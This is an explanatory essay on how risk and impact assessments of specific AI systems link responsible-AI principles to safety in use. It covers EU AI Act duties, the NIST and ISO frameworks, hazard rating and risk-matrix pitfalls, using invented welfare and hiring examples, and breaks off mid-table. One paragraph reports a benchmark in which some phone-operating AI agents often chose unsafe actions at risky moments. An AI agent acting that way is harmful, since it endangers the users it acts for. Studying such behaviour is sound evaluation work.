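# Risk assessment of particular AI systems: does it connect responsible-AI principles to safety in use?

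## What a risk assessment of an AI system is

A risk assessment of an AI system is a documented judgement of what harms that system may cause in one stated use and whether those harms are acceptable. Companies, hospitals and public bodies carry out these assessments before they start using a system, sometimes because the law requires it. An impact assessment is a risk assessment that focuses on effects on people and society, usually in the form of a questionnaire.

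Suppose a city is considering software that flags welfare applications for investigation, as Amsterdam once did. The software compares each new application with past cases and flags those that look likely to contain errors or fraud. A caseworker then investigates. The supplier can show that the software finds more incorrect claims than staff find on their own, which is useful but does not show that the software is safe. The city also needs to know how often honest applicants are investigated, how this affects them, whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group, and whether caseworkers catch them in time. It has to compare all of this with how it picks cases today. Someone then has to decide how many mistakes are too many, because test results cannot determine that.

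### Principles, benefits and rules

The city will find plenty of general guidance in the form of principles, which state what AI should respect but set no measure or threshold. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A month earlier, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, had presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), with seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data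 governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Neither document is legally binding. Under the OECD text, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but readers must decide for themselves which risks are reasonable.

Ethical guidelines for AI name many of the same principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The survey also found considerable disagreement about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. For some issuers transparency meant publishing source code, for others disclosing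 how a system uses data, and for others announcing that AI is in use. A welfare department could endorse transparency and still not know which of these to do. Principles can also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, as Jobin and colleagues point out, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

Risk-benefit analysis is one way to handle such conflicts. It weighs a system's benefits to people against its harms to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends something like this in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) bases the decision to deploy a system on its risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, with input from a broad set of interested parties. Another chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), adds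 that a system meant to replace or support human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to construct. The result also depends on whose well-being the analysis counts, as Jobin and colleagues briefly note. In the welfare case, the system saves the city money, but applicants suffer from its mistakes.

The law then limits the trade-offs the city may make, and at least three regulatory models are relevant. Product-safety law requires the software's maker to reduce its dangers to an acceptable level before selling it. The EU's AI Act largely follows this model. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers of "high-risk" systems must run a documented risk-management process and pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Data-protection law focuses on the people whose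 information the software processes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, which can include profiling. Anti-discrimination law compares groups, usually by testing whether a practice puts people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or disability, at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A practice can fail that test even if it works well on average.

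### Hazard, harm and risk

Most risk assessment vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, gives the usual definitions. It defines harm as injury to health, or damage to property or the environment. This is too narrow for the welfare case, since an honest applicant who spends two months under suspicion may suffer none of these. NIST uses a broader notion of harm that includes harm to civil liberties and rights, and to groups and communities as well as individuals.

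A hazard is a condition in which a system can cause harm. If the software learned from past investigations that concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, that is a hazard even before it harms anyone. A risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC divide likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a harmful event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has happened.

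Suppose that 10,000 honest people apply in a year and the software screens all of them (exposure). It wrongly flags 400 (the event). Caseworkers clear half of these at first glance, before an investigation opens (the chance of avoiding harm). The other 200, or 2 per cent of the honest applicants, are investigated. Without the caseworkers' check, the likelihood would be 4 per cent. Severity is how much the investigation harms them, in this case through a payment that comes weeks late and perhaps missed rent. The residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, combines the 2 per cent likelihood with that severity.

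Whether the city may accept that residual risk depends on an acceptability criterion, which can't be derived from the figures alone. Suppose that today, without software, caseworkers wrongly investigate 300 honest applicants a year, spread evenly over the population. With the software, the total falls to 200. But suppose one minority accounts for 2,000 of the honest applicants and 100 of the 200 wrongful investigations. Its members' likelihood of being wrongly investigated has risen from 3 to 5 per cent, while everyone else's has fallen from 3 to 1.25 per cent. A risk-benefit analysis of the whole population would favour the software. Someone who starts from anti-discrimination law would want a very good justification before accepting it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes judgements of acceptable risk as unavoidably value-laden. This seems right, because both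 sides could agree on every figure above and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They recommend avoiding the word "safe" as an adjective where possible, because people tend to hear it as a promise that nothing can go wrong, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers confuse safety with a system doing what its designers intended. Safety engineers also have to analyze harms that arise when a system meets its specification. For example, welfare software that predicts exactly what the city asked it to predict can still harm people if the city chose the wrong thing to predict.

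### Four activities that people confuse

Organisations often use the term "risk assessment" for work that does not answer the city's question, such as risk management across a whole organisation. Khlaaf distinguishes this continuous process, which covers all of an organisation's risks, from the assessment of a particular system, which is only one component of it. An organisation can be certified under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, objectives and arrangements for improvement. If the city's supplier holds that certificate, the city knows something about how the supplier works, but not how often the software flags honest people.

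Sorting AI systems into legal classes is also different from assessing their risks. The AI Act distinguishes prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a remainder with few or no duties. The class depends mostly on the type of product or its use, and it determines which duties apply. Two welfare tools with the same function would normally be in the same class even if one made ten times as many mistakes as the other.

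Evaluations of models produce most of the published numbers about AI safety. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides them into tests of capabilities (what a model can do) and of propensities (how it tends to behave), and notes that they mostly run without the interface, users and purpose of a real deployment. Even within model testing, a capability score is a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared AI agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks, at 53.0 and 52.8 per cent. At risky moments, counting only cases where the agent produced a relevant action, Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely 88.0 per cent of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 only 31.4 per cent.

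The city needs an assessment of one system in one use. Khlaaf proposes starting with an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the stated conditions under which a system should work and for which someone has judged its safety. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. For the welfare software, the domain would state which benefits and applicants it covers, what data it reads, who sees the flags and what those people may do with them. A general-purpose model can serve many uses its developer never specified. Khlaaf argues that each intended use needs its own assessment, because there are too many possible applications to assess the model in general.

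The use includes the organisation around the software. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) argues that existing frameworks focus mostly on the AI system or the organisation that develops and manages it, and less on whether the institution receiving it has the staff, authority and workflows to use it responsibly. In the invented figures above, caseworkers who clear half of the wrong flags cut the likelihood of harm from 4 to 2 per cent. A city with half the caseworkers might not get that reduction with the same software.

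### Safe, trustworthy, compliant

A system is safe if the harm it may cause is low enough, trustworthy if reliance on it is warranted, and compliant if the people responsible for it followed the rules. These properties overlap, and much writing on AI policy uses the three terms interchangeably, but a system can have one property without the others. The welfare software would do little harm to applicants if caseworkers ignored every flag, but nobody would have reason to rely on it. A city can also complete every required form for a system that turns out to be harmful, or fail to complete the forms for a harmless one.

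*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the most exact account of warranted reliance. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated expectation of it, if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so warranted trust should change when the model's ability to keep the contract changes. If caseworkers would follow the software's flags just as readily after it got worse, their trust is unwarranted, even while the software performs well.

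The EU's approach ties the three properties closely together. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) concluded that the Commission's proposal for the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, which experts judge mainly through conformity assessments. They object that an institution has to maintain trustworthiness over time, through controls, communication and accountability, so a label granted before market entry cannot establish it. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* more sympathetically describes the CE marking on compliant high-risk systems as a proxy for trustworthiness, a shortcut under regulatory oversight. Most applicants cannot inspect welfare software themselves, so some shortcut seems unavoidable. How good this one is depends on whether the procedure behind the mark reflects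 what happens in use, which is an empirical question.

### From principle to monitoring

To connect a principle to safety in use, an assessment has to complete a chain of seven links. The table shows these links for one principle in the welfare example, again with invented figures.

| Link | In the welfare example |
|---|---|
| Principle | The software should treat groups of applicants fairly. |
| Possible harm | Honest members of one group face investigation, and late payments, more often than others. |
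| Measure | The share of honest applicants in each group whom the city investigates. |
| Threshold | No group's share may exceed the city-wide share by more than a quarter. |
| Decision | In a trial the minority's share is 5 per cent against 2 per cent city-wide, so the city does not launch. |
| Safeguard | The supplier changes the model, and a second caseworker reviews each flag before an investigation opens. A new trial then has to meet the threshold. |
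| Monitoring | After launch the city recalculates the shares every quarter and suspends the software if a group exceeds the threshold. |

Many assessment methods have left out part of this chain. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profits. Eleven named the principles behind them, but only five organised their questions by principle. All those that set out a step-by-step procedure relied on questionnaires or checklists, so the result depended heavily on the assessor's judgement. Only two considered the risks that mitigation leaves behind or creates, and both did so briefly. The researchers collected these frameworks in November 2022, before the AI Act became law, so newer ones may well do better. The link from assessment to decision can be made explicit, as in the *Guideline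 for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), under which an assessor may not call an application trustworthy if an unacceptable residual risk remains in any area that needs medium or high protection.

The step from principle to measure may be the hardest, because it can fail without anyone noticing. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone shares an ethical purpose. They found that professional and institutional settings shaped which concerns people recognised as ethical problems and which of those influenced the design. Choices about data and categories often seem merely technical, but they determine what errors a system can make. Fourteen interviews in one field cannot show how common this is, but the welfare case involves a similar choice, because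 a developer has to decide what counts as "fraud" in the training data. If the developer uses whatever past investigators recorded as fraud, the software may reproduce their habits, and a fairness test that uses the same records may not reveal it.

Monitoring matters because a measurement taken before launch can go out of date, or may never have matched real conditions. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Monitoring is also harder for the city because it learns the truth mainly about the people it investigates. To find out what the software misses, it would have to investigate some unflagged applicants too, ideally a random sample, which would impose its own burden.

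Each of the following sections tests some of these links, and what can be learned depends on the kind of evidence. Laws and official forms show which links an assessor must complete, but not whether anyone does so. Experiments can show whether different people reach the same rating from the same information. If their ratings differ, the verdict depends partly on who made it. Even when they agree, they may all be wrong. Interviews and surveys show how people work and what they worry about, as far as they are aware of it and willing to say. Published assessments show which links an organisation documented, but organisations choose what to publish. Tests of systems in use give the most direct evidence of harm and can contradict an assessment outright, though usually for a limited set of systems and outcomes. A single case followed from design to shutdown can show how a failure in one link affects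 the others, but not how often that happens elsewhere.

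## What laws and official forms require

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system's provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, to assess the product. Certain deployers, which use the system, must then assess how their use of it may affect people's fundamental rights.

Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

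A system that is on the market before its start date under the Act's high-risk rules comes under them only if someone significantly changes its design. This exemption applies to the type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy in time can keep selling the same design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A city that launched its welfare software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules applied, although data-protection and anti-discrimination law would apply throughout.

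### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk, both shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. The first covers a system that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. These uses include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so the welfare software would probably be high-risk.

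Many cases are harder to classify, and the Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation closed in July, and as of 20 November the Commission had not adopted a final version, according to Legal 500. Under the draft, a system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. Adding a human who makes the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the intended purpose stays the same. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not take it out either, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

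Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The provider can claim the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The draft guidelines read these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks them does not. In hiring, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), a tool that extracts information from CVs can qualify, but one that ranks candidates cannot.

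The draft limits preparatory tasks to general input, such as pointing the caseworker to the relevant legal provisions. The welfare software's flag evaluates a specific case, so the supplier could not claim the exemption under the draft by arguing that the flag only prepares the caseworker's assessment. The exemption is also never available to systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or behaviour. Predicting which applicants have filed incorrect claims looks like a clear case of profiling.

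The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can request the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. However, the European Commission states in the draft that once a system meets one of the four conditions, there is no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. A system can therefore leave the high-risk class without anyone estimating how likely or severe its harms are.

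An exemption also removes the deployer's duties. If the supplier wrongly claims one, the city may believe it has no assessment to do. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database, where they could at least see that the supplier has claimed an exemption. A wrong claim may be an honest mistake or evasion, since people can classify the same system differently.

The Act comes closest to a risk-benefit analysis in Article 7, which covers changes to the list of uses. When the Commission considers adding a use, it must take eleven criteria into account, including reports of past harm, how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out, how easily someone can reverse the result, and the size and likelihood of the benefits. These criteria would be sensible for a single system too, but Article 7 applies them to a whole category of use. The articles on assessing a single system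 do not mention benefits.

### The provider's assessment

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate the risks that may arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns from monitoring after the sale, and adopt measures against the risks it finds. It should first try to design a risk out, then control what it cannot remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

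The provider also has to test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. If it could set the thresholds after seeing the results, it could always pass. But the provider still chooses the metrics and thresholds, and the Act only requires them to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. This limit is fair given what a software company can control, but it leaves some causes of harm, such as a city's shortage of caseworkers, largely outside the provider's assessment.

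For most listed uses, nobody outside the company checks the assessment before launch. The provider checks whether its system complies with the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE marking and registers the system. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment body, as the European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus. The welfare software's supplier would therefore certify its own system, though an authority could investigate later.

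A European standard is meant to make Article 9 more concrete. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft of this standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, is numbered prEN 18228, though Data Protection Report calls it prEN 18288.

The standard is still a draft. The drafting group finished it in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and it went out for comment in May 2026. The comment period ran until 9 July in Finland, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026), and until 11 November in Germany, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.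 That would leave providers about eight months before the rules for listed uses begin, if there are no delays and the Official Journal citation follows quickly.

Even the finished standard may not give the welfare software's supplier a limit on how many applicants can be wrongly flagged. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC state that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It sets out a process for arriving at the criteria, with separate steps for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, and includes an annex on interferences with fundamental rights. This approach is reasonable because the standard has to cover many kinds of product and service, and no single number could suit them all. However, two suppliers of welfare software could both follow the standard while accepting very different error rates.

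### The deployer's assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. It also does not apply to most private employers, so a company that screens job applicants with a high-risk tool usually does not have to do a FRIA, but a city that uses the same tool must do one.

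A FRIA has six parts. The city would describe:

- the process in which it will use the software;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how human oversight will work, following the provider's instructions;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and how people can complain.

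These are useful things to write down, and a city that did so carefully might notice problems it had missed. But Article 27 gives no method for estimating the likelihood or severity of a harm, sets no limit on either, and does not require the city to conclude that the risks are acceptable. Once the assessment is complete, the city notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. Article 27 does not require that authority's approval before launch.

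The city will have to use an official form for this. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questions follow the structure of Article 27, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers that wanted to try the form on one of their own systems had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. Deployers must use the final form, and an online tool will help them fill it in. Article 27 does not provide for a verdict, so whether deployers record one may depend on how the Commission words the final questions.

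*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a more structured method. It is advice for EU-funded researchers and expressly not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and do not average across rights. Low ratings for other rights therefore cannot offset a serious threat to one.

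A bad result has stronger consequences under data-protection law. The impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) must cover whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, as well as its risks. If the residual risk is high, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, as Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* explains. The welfare software would probably need both assessments, because it profiles applicants. The AI Act lets the city refer to its data-protection assessment in the FRIA instead of repeating it. The same high risk could then oblige the city to consult one authority before launch but only to notify another.

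*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, warns that the duty may fall short because its scope is limited and its procedural safeguards are minimal. The criticism seems right about the decision to launch but less persuasive about what happens afterwards, because Article 26 gives deployers other duties. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in Article 79, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. Public authorities also may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. A city can therefore have a duty to stop using a system, but that duty arises from evidence of danger in use, not from the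 FRIA's result.

### What each side needs from the other

An accurate estimate of harm needs knowledge from both the supplier and the city. The supplier knows how it built the welfare software and how the software performed in tests, while the city knows who applies for benefits, how busy its caseworkers are and what an investigation does to a family.

Under Article 13 of the Act, the supplier must give the city instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must cover performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". If the supplier decides that group figures are not appropriate, the city has to write about risks to particular groups without knowing how often the software makes errors for each of them. The city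 should probably require these figures in its contract.

Before launch, less information flows from deployers to providers than the other way. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the training and experience it can expect of the deployer and the "presumable context" of use, so the provider works from assumptions about its customers. Deployers report problems once they are using the system, after the provider has finished its pre-market assessment.

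Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the software so that caseworkers can understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The supplier's instructions might say that a trained caseworker should review every flag. The city then describes this review in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), as Article 27 requires. Both have now documented the safeguard, but neither has necessarily measured how many wrong flags the caseworkers catch. Article 9 allows the supplier to test the system in real-world conditions before launch but does not require it.

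The problem is harder when a deployer builds its own tool. If the city set up a general-purpose model to screen welfare applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the Article 9 assessment itself. The original provider would have to give the city technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. The Omnibus spelled out these duties, and Legal 500 reports that breaches can now cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. However, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A city that ignored such a restriction would still have to do the full assessment, but would have no right under this rule to the information it needs.

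### Instruments outside the AI Act

Elsewhere, most instruments are voluntary, and the binding ones use different tests. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and society. HUDERIA, a method adopted by a Council of Europe committee in November 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It combines analysis of the system's context, consultation with affected people, an assessment of impacts and a plan to reduce them.

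A federal memorandum and a Colorado law impose duties. The White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which covers high-risk AI, in 2024, and in 2025 postponed its start to June 2026. The table describes the memorandum as issued and the Colorado law as first enacted, so it shows their original design rather than the duties in force today.

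| Instrument | Who assesses, and when | Against what | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to, throughout the system's life | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Nobody outside, unless the organisation invites them | Development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations that develop or use AI, on a schedule they set | Thresholds they set themselves | Nobody outside, unless the organisation invites them | The organisation decides |
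| HUDERIA | Public bodies or companies, from planning onwards, with repeat reviews | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each country decides | The assessor draws up a mitigation plan |
| M-25-21 (2025 text) | Federal agencies, before they deploy high-impact AI | Minimum practices, including testing, an impact assessment and human oversight | A reviewer inside the agency; its chief AI officer can grant waivers | The agency stops using a system that does not follow the practices |
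| Colorado (2024 text) | Deployers, every year and after substantial changes | Foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | The state's attorney general | The deployer reports any discrimination it discovers |

M-25-21 has the clearest consequence of the five because an agency must stop using a system if it hasn't followed the required practices. But an agency could follow all of them and still have a high rate of harm. Colorado's original law required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. That duty is easier to enforce than a general principle of fairness, but it doesn't cover mistakes that affect everyone equally. Other governments use numerical measures. Canada's federal questionnaire turns answers into a score that determines which safeguards apply, and New York City makes employers publish bias figures for some hiring tools without setting a pass mark.

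### Measures and thresholds

Researchers who compared assessment methods before the AI Act became law found similar gaps, as Xia and colleagues did in the 16 frameworks they examined. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl and colleagues, 2023) started from 181 documents and identified 38 methods for assessing AI's impacts. The methods shared some features but differed in content, structure and how to carry them out. The review concluded that such assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion about AI's consequences. That purpose is reasonable, but it does not require an assessment to end in a decision.

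The AI Act goes further than most of those methods. It names the interests at stake, requires the provider to look for harms and reduce them, and makes both the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. It also requires a measure and a threshold but lets the provider choose both, and that choice can determine the result of the assessment.

In the invented welfare example, the software wrongly flags 400 of 10,000 honest applicants, or 4 per cent. If the supplier decided beforehand to allow wrong flags for up to 5 per cent of honest applicants overall, the software passes. If caseworkers clear half of the wrong flags in every group, the 100 wrongful investigations in the minority come from 200 wrong flags. That is 10 per cent of the minority's 2,000 honest applicants, compared with 2.5 per cent of everyone else, so the software fails if the same 5 per cent limit applies to each group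 separately.

An authority could object to the supplier's choice. Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and Article 10 requires providers that train their systems on data to check that data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A supplier that had looked only at the overall rate would have a weak defence. But the authority would have to argue this case by case, probably after the launch, and it would still have no official figure for the largest acceptable difference between groups.

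## How harms are identified and scored

To choose sensible metrics and thresholds, a provider first has to work out what harm its system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. In most methods, assessors describe the use, list the hazards, rate each one for likelihood and severity, and combine the ratings into a level or a ranking. How they combine the ratings can change the result even when everyone agrees on the hazards.

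Suppose a company wants software to screen applicants for accounting jobs. The software reads each CV and ranks the applicants, and recruiters interview people from the top of the list.

### What counts as a safety problem

Khlaaf uses two requirements for a self-driving car to illustrate the difference between a system that works as intended and a safe one. The system requirement, which describes what the car is supposed to do, is that it should get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane line if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts off a motorcyclist to make its turn meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

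The CV software could fail in the same way. If the company asks for a ranking that matches its recruiters' past choices, and those recruiters avoided people with career breaks, the software meets that request by putting such people at the bottom.

Khlaaf applies the same reasoning to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals match human values, and treats it as one more system requirement that doesn't establish safety when met. Someone still has to assess the risks, Khlaaf argues, because a complex system built with good intentions can cause harms its designers never explored. An alignment researcher might object that a truly aligned system would be safe, since human values include not hurting people. Khlaaf's argument is persuasive for the CV software, though, because the company may sincerely want fair hiring and have no idea how the ranking treats career breaks.

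Khlaaf also criticises AI researchers for borrowing techniques that engineers developed for hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list the ways each component of a machine can fail and what happens when it does. This works well for parts such as valves and circuit boards, which fail at random but at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a flaw in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Machine learning makes the analysis even harder because developers design the learning process but not what the model learns from it.

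One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. It may miss cancers on darker skin even though no component has broken, so a component-by-component analysis could easily overlook the hazard. Conventional checks still matter for the code around a model. Khlaaf cites research in which an invalid numerical value caused uncontrolled acceleration in an autonomous vehicle, the kind of fault ordinary software testing can find.

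### Drawing the boundaries

An assessment of the whole system needs boundaries, and Khlaaf uses the operational design domain to set them. For AI systems outside driving, Khlaaf describes the domain in five categories, which the company could fill in like this:

- **Application:** screening for entry-level accounting jobs in one country, with no use for promotions or other professions.
- **People:** applicants, recruiters, the supplier's developers and the workers who labelled the training data.
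- **Vector**, meaning the part of the system through which a harm can arise or spread: the training data, the model, the upload page and the ranked list that recruiters see.
- **Protected characteristics:** race, sex, age, disability and others.
- **Assets:** the company's data, computing equipment, money and staff.

The "people" category needs to include each person's role as well as their name. Khlaaf distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop", the person who oversees or corrects an AI system, and warns that vagueness about this role can hide risks. For example, a recruiter whose job is to correct bad rankings needs time and access to the CVs, but one whose job is to take responsibility for the decision may have neither.

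Khlaaf compares this approach to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. The comparison is helpful, although an aircraft's limits are easier to observe. A pilot can read the altitude, but the CV software may give no warning when many of this month's applicants have foreign degrees that never appeared in its tests. Defining a domain therefore protects people only if someone checks that the system is still being used within it.

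### Listing hazards and rating them

Once the domain is defined, assessors go through combinations of its categories and ask what could go wrong in each. Khlaaf recommends splitting this work among people with backgrounds in policy, safety, security, engineering and law. For each hazard, they record its source, its trigger, the people it affects and its possible effects. In the skin-cancer example, the source is the model's training, the trigger is use on a patient with non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of a missed cancer. Another of Khlaaf's entries covers workers who label hateful text about their own gender identity and may suffer lasting mental distress. Assessors would miss these workers if they considered only the finished product's users.

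For the CV software, one entry might list past hiring decisions as the source and an application from someone with a two-year career break as the trigger. The effect would be that the software ranks the applicant below equally qualified people, which would mostly affect mothers and carers.

The assessors then rate each hazard. Khlaaf adapts a US military standard with four levels of severity. "Catastrophic" includes death and permanent total disability, "critical" includes serious errors that affect many people, "major" includes those that affect a few, and "minor" covers harm with no long-term effects. Likelihood has five levels: frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable. Khlaaf's template gives the skin-cancer hazard the code 2B, for critical and probable. Assessors add safeguards and rate the hazard again until no undesirable risk remains.

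These bands can be ambiguous. Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", which means either that its probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 or that it "will occur several times". Suppose the CV software badly misjudges 1 in 2,000 applicants and the company receives 100,000 applications a year. The probability is too low for the "occasional" band, but the error will happen about 50 times a year. Two careful assessors could choose different bands depending on whether they consider one applicant or the whole year.

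Even the first figure, 1 in 2,000, has to be estimated somehow. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihoods as an open problem that needs new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. Until those exist, many likelihood ratings for AI systems will be partly guesswork.

### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell shows a priority, often as a traffic-light colour. The format is popular because it needs little data and is easy to read.

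A matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose, for example, that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that risk is their product. Ratings below 0.1 are low, from 0.1 to 0.5 are medium, and above 0.5 are high.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Cell in the matrix | Risk (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
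| Hazard A | 0.49 | 0.49 | Medium–medium | 0.24 |
| Hazard B | 0.51 | 0.11 | High–medium | 0.056 |

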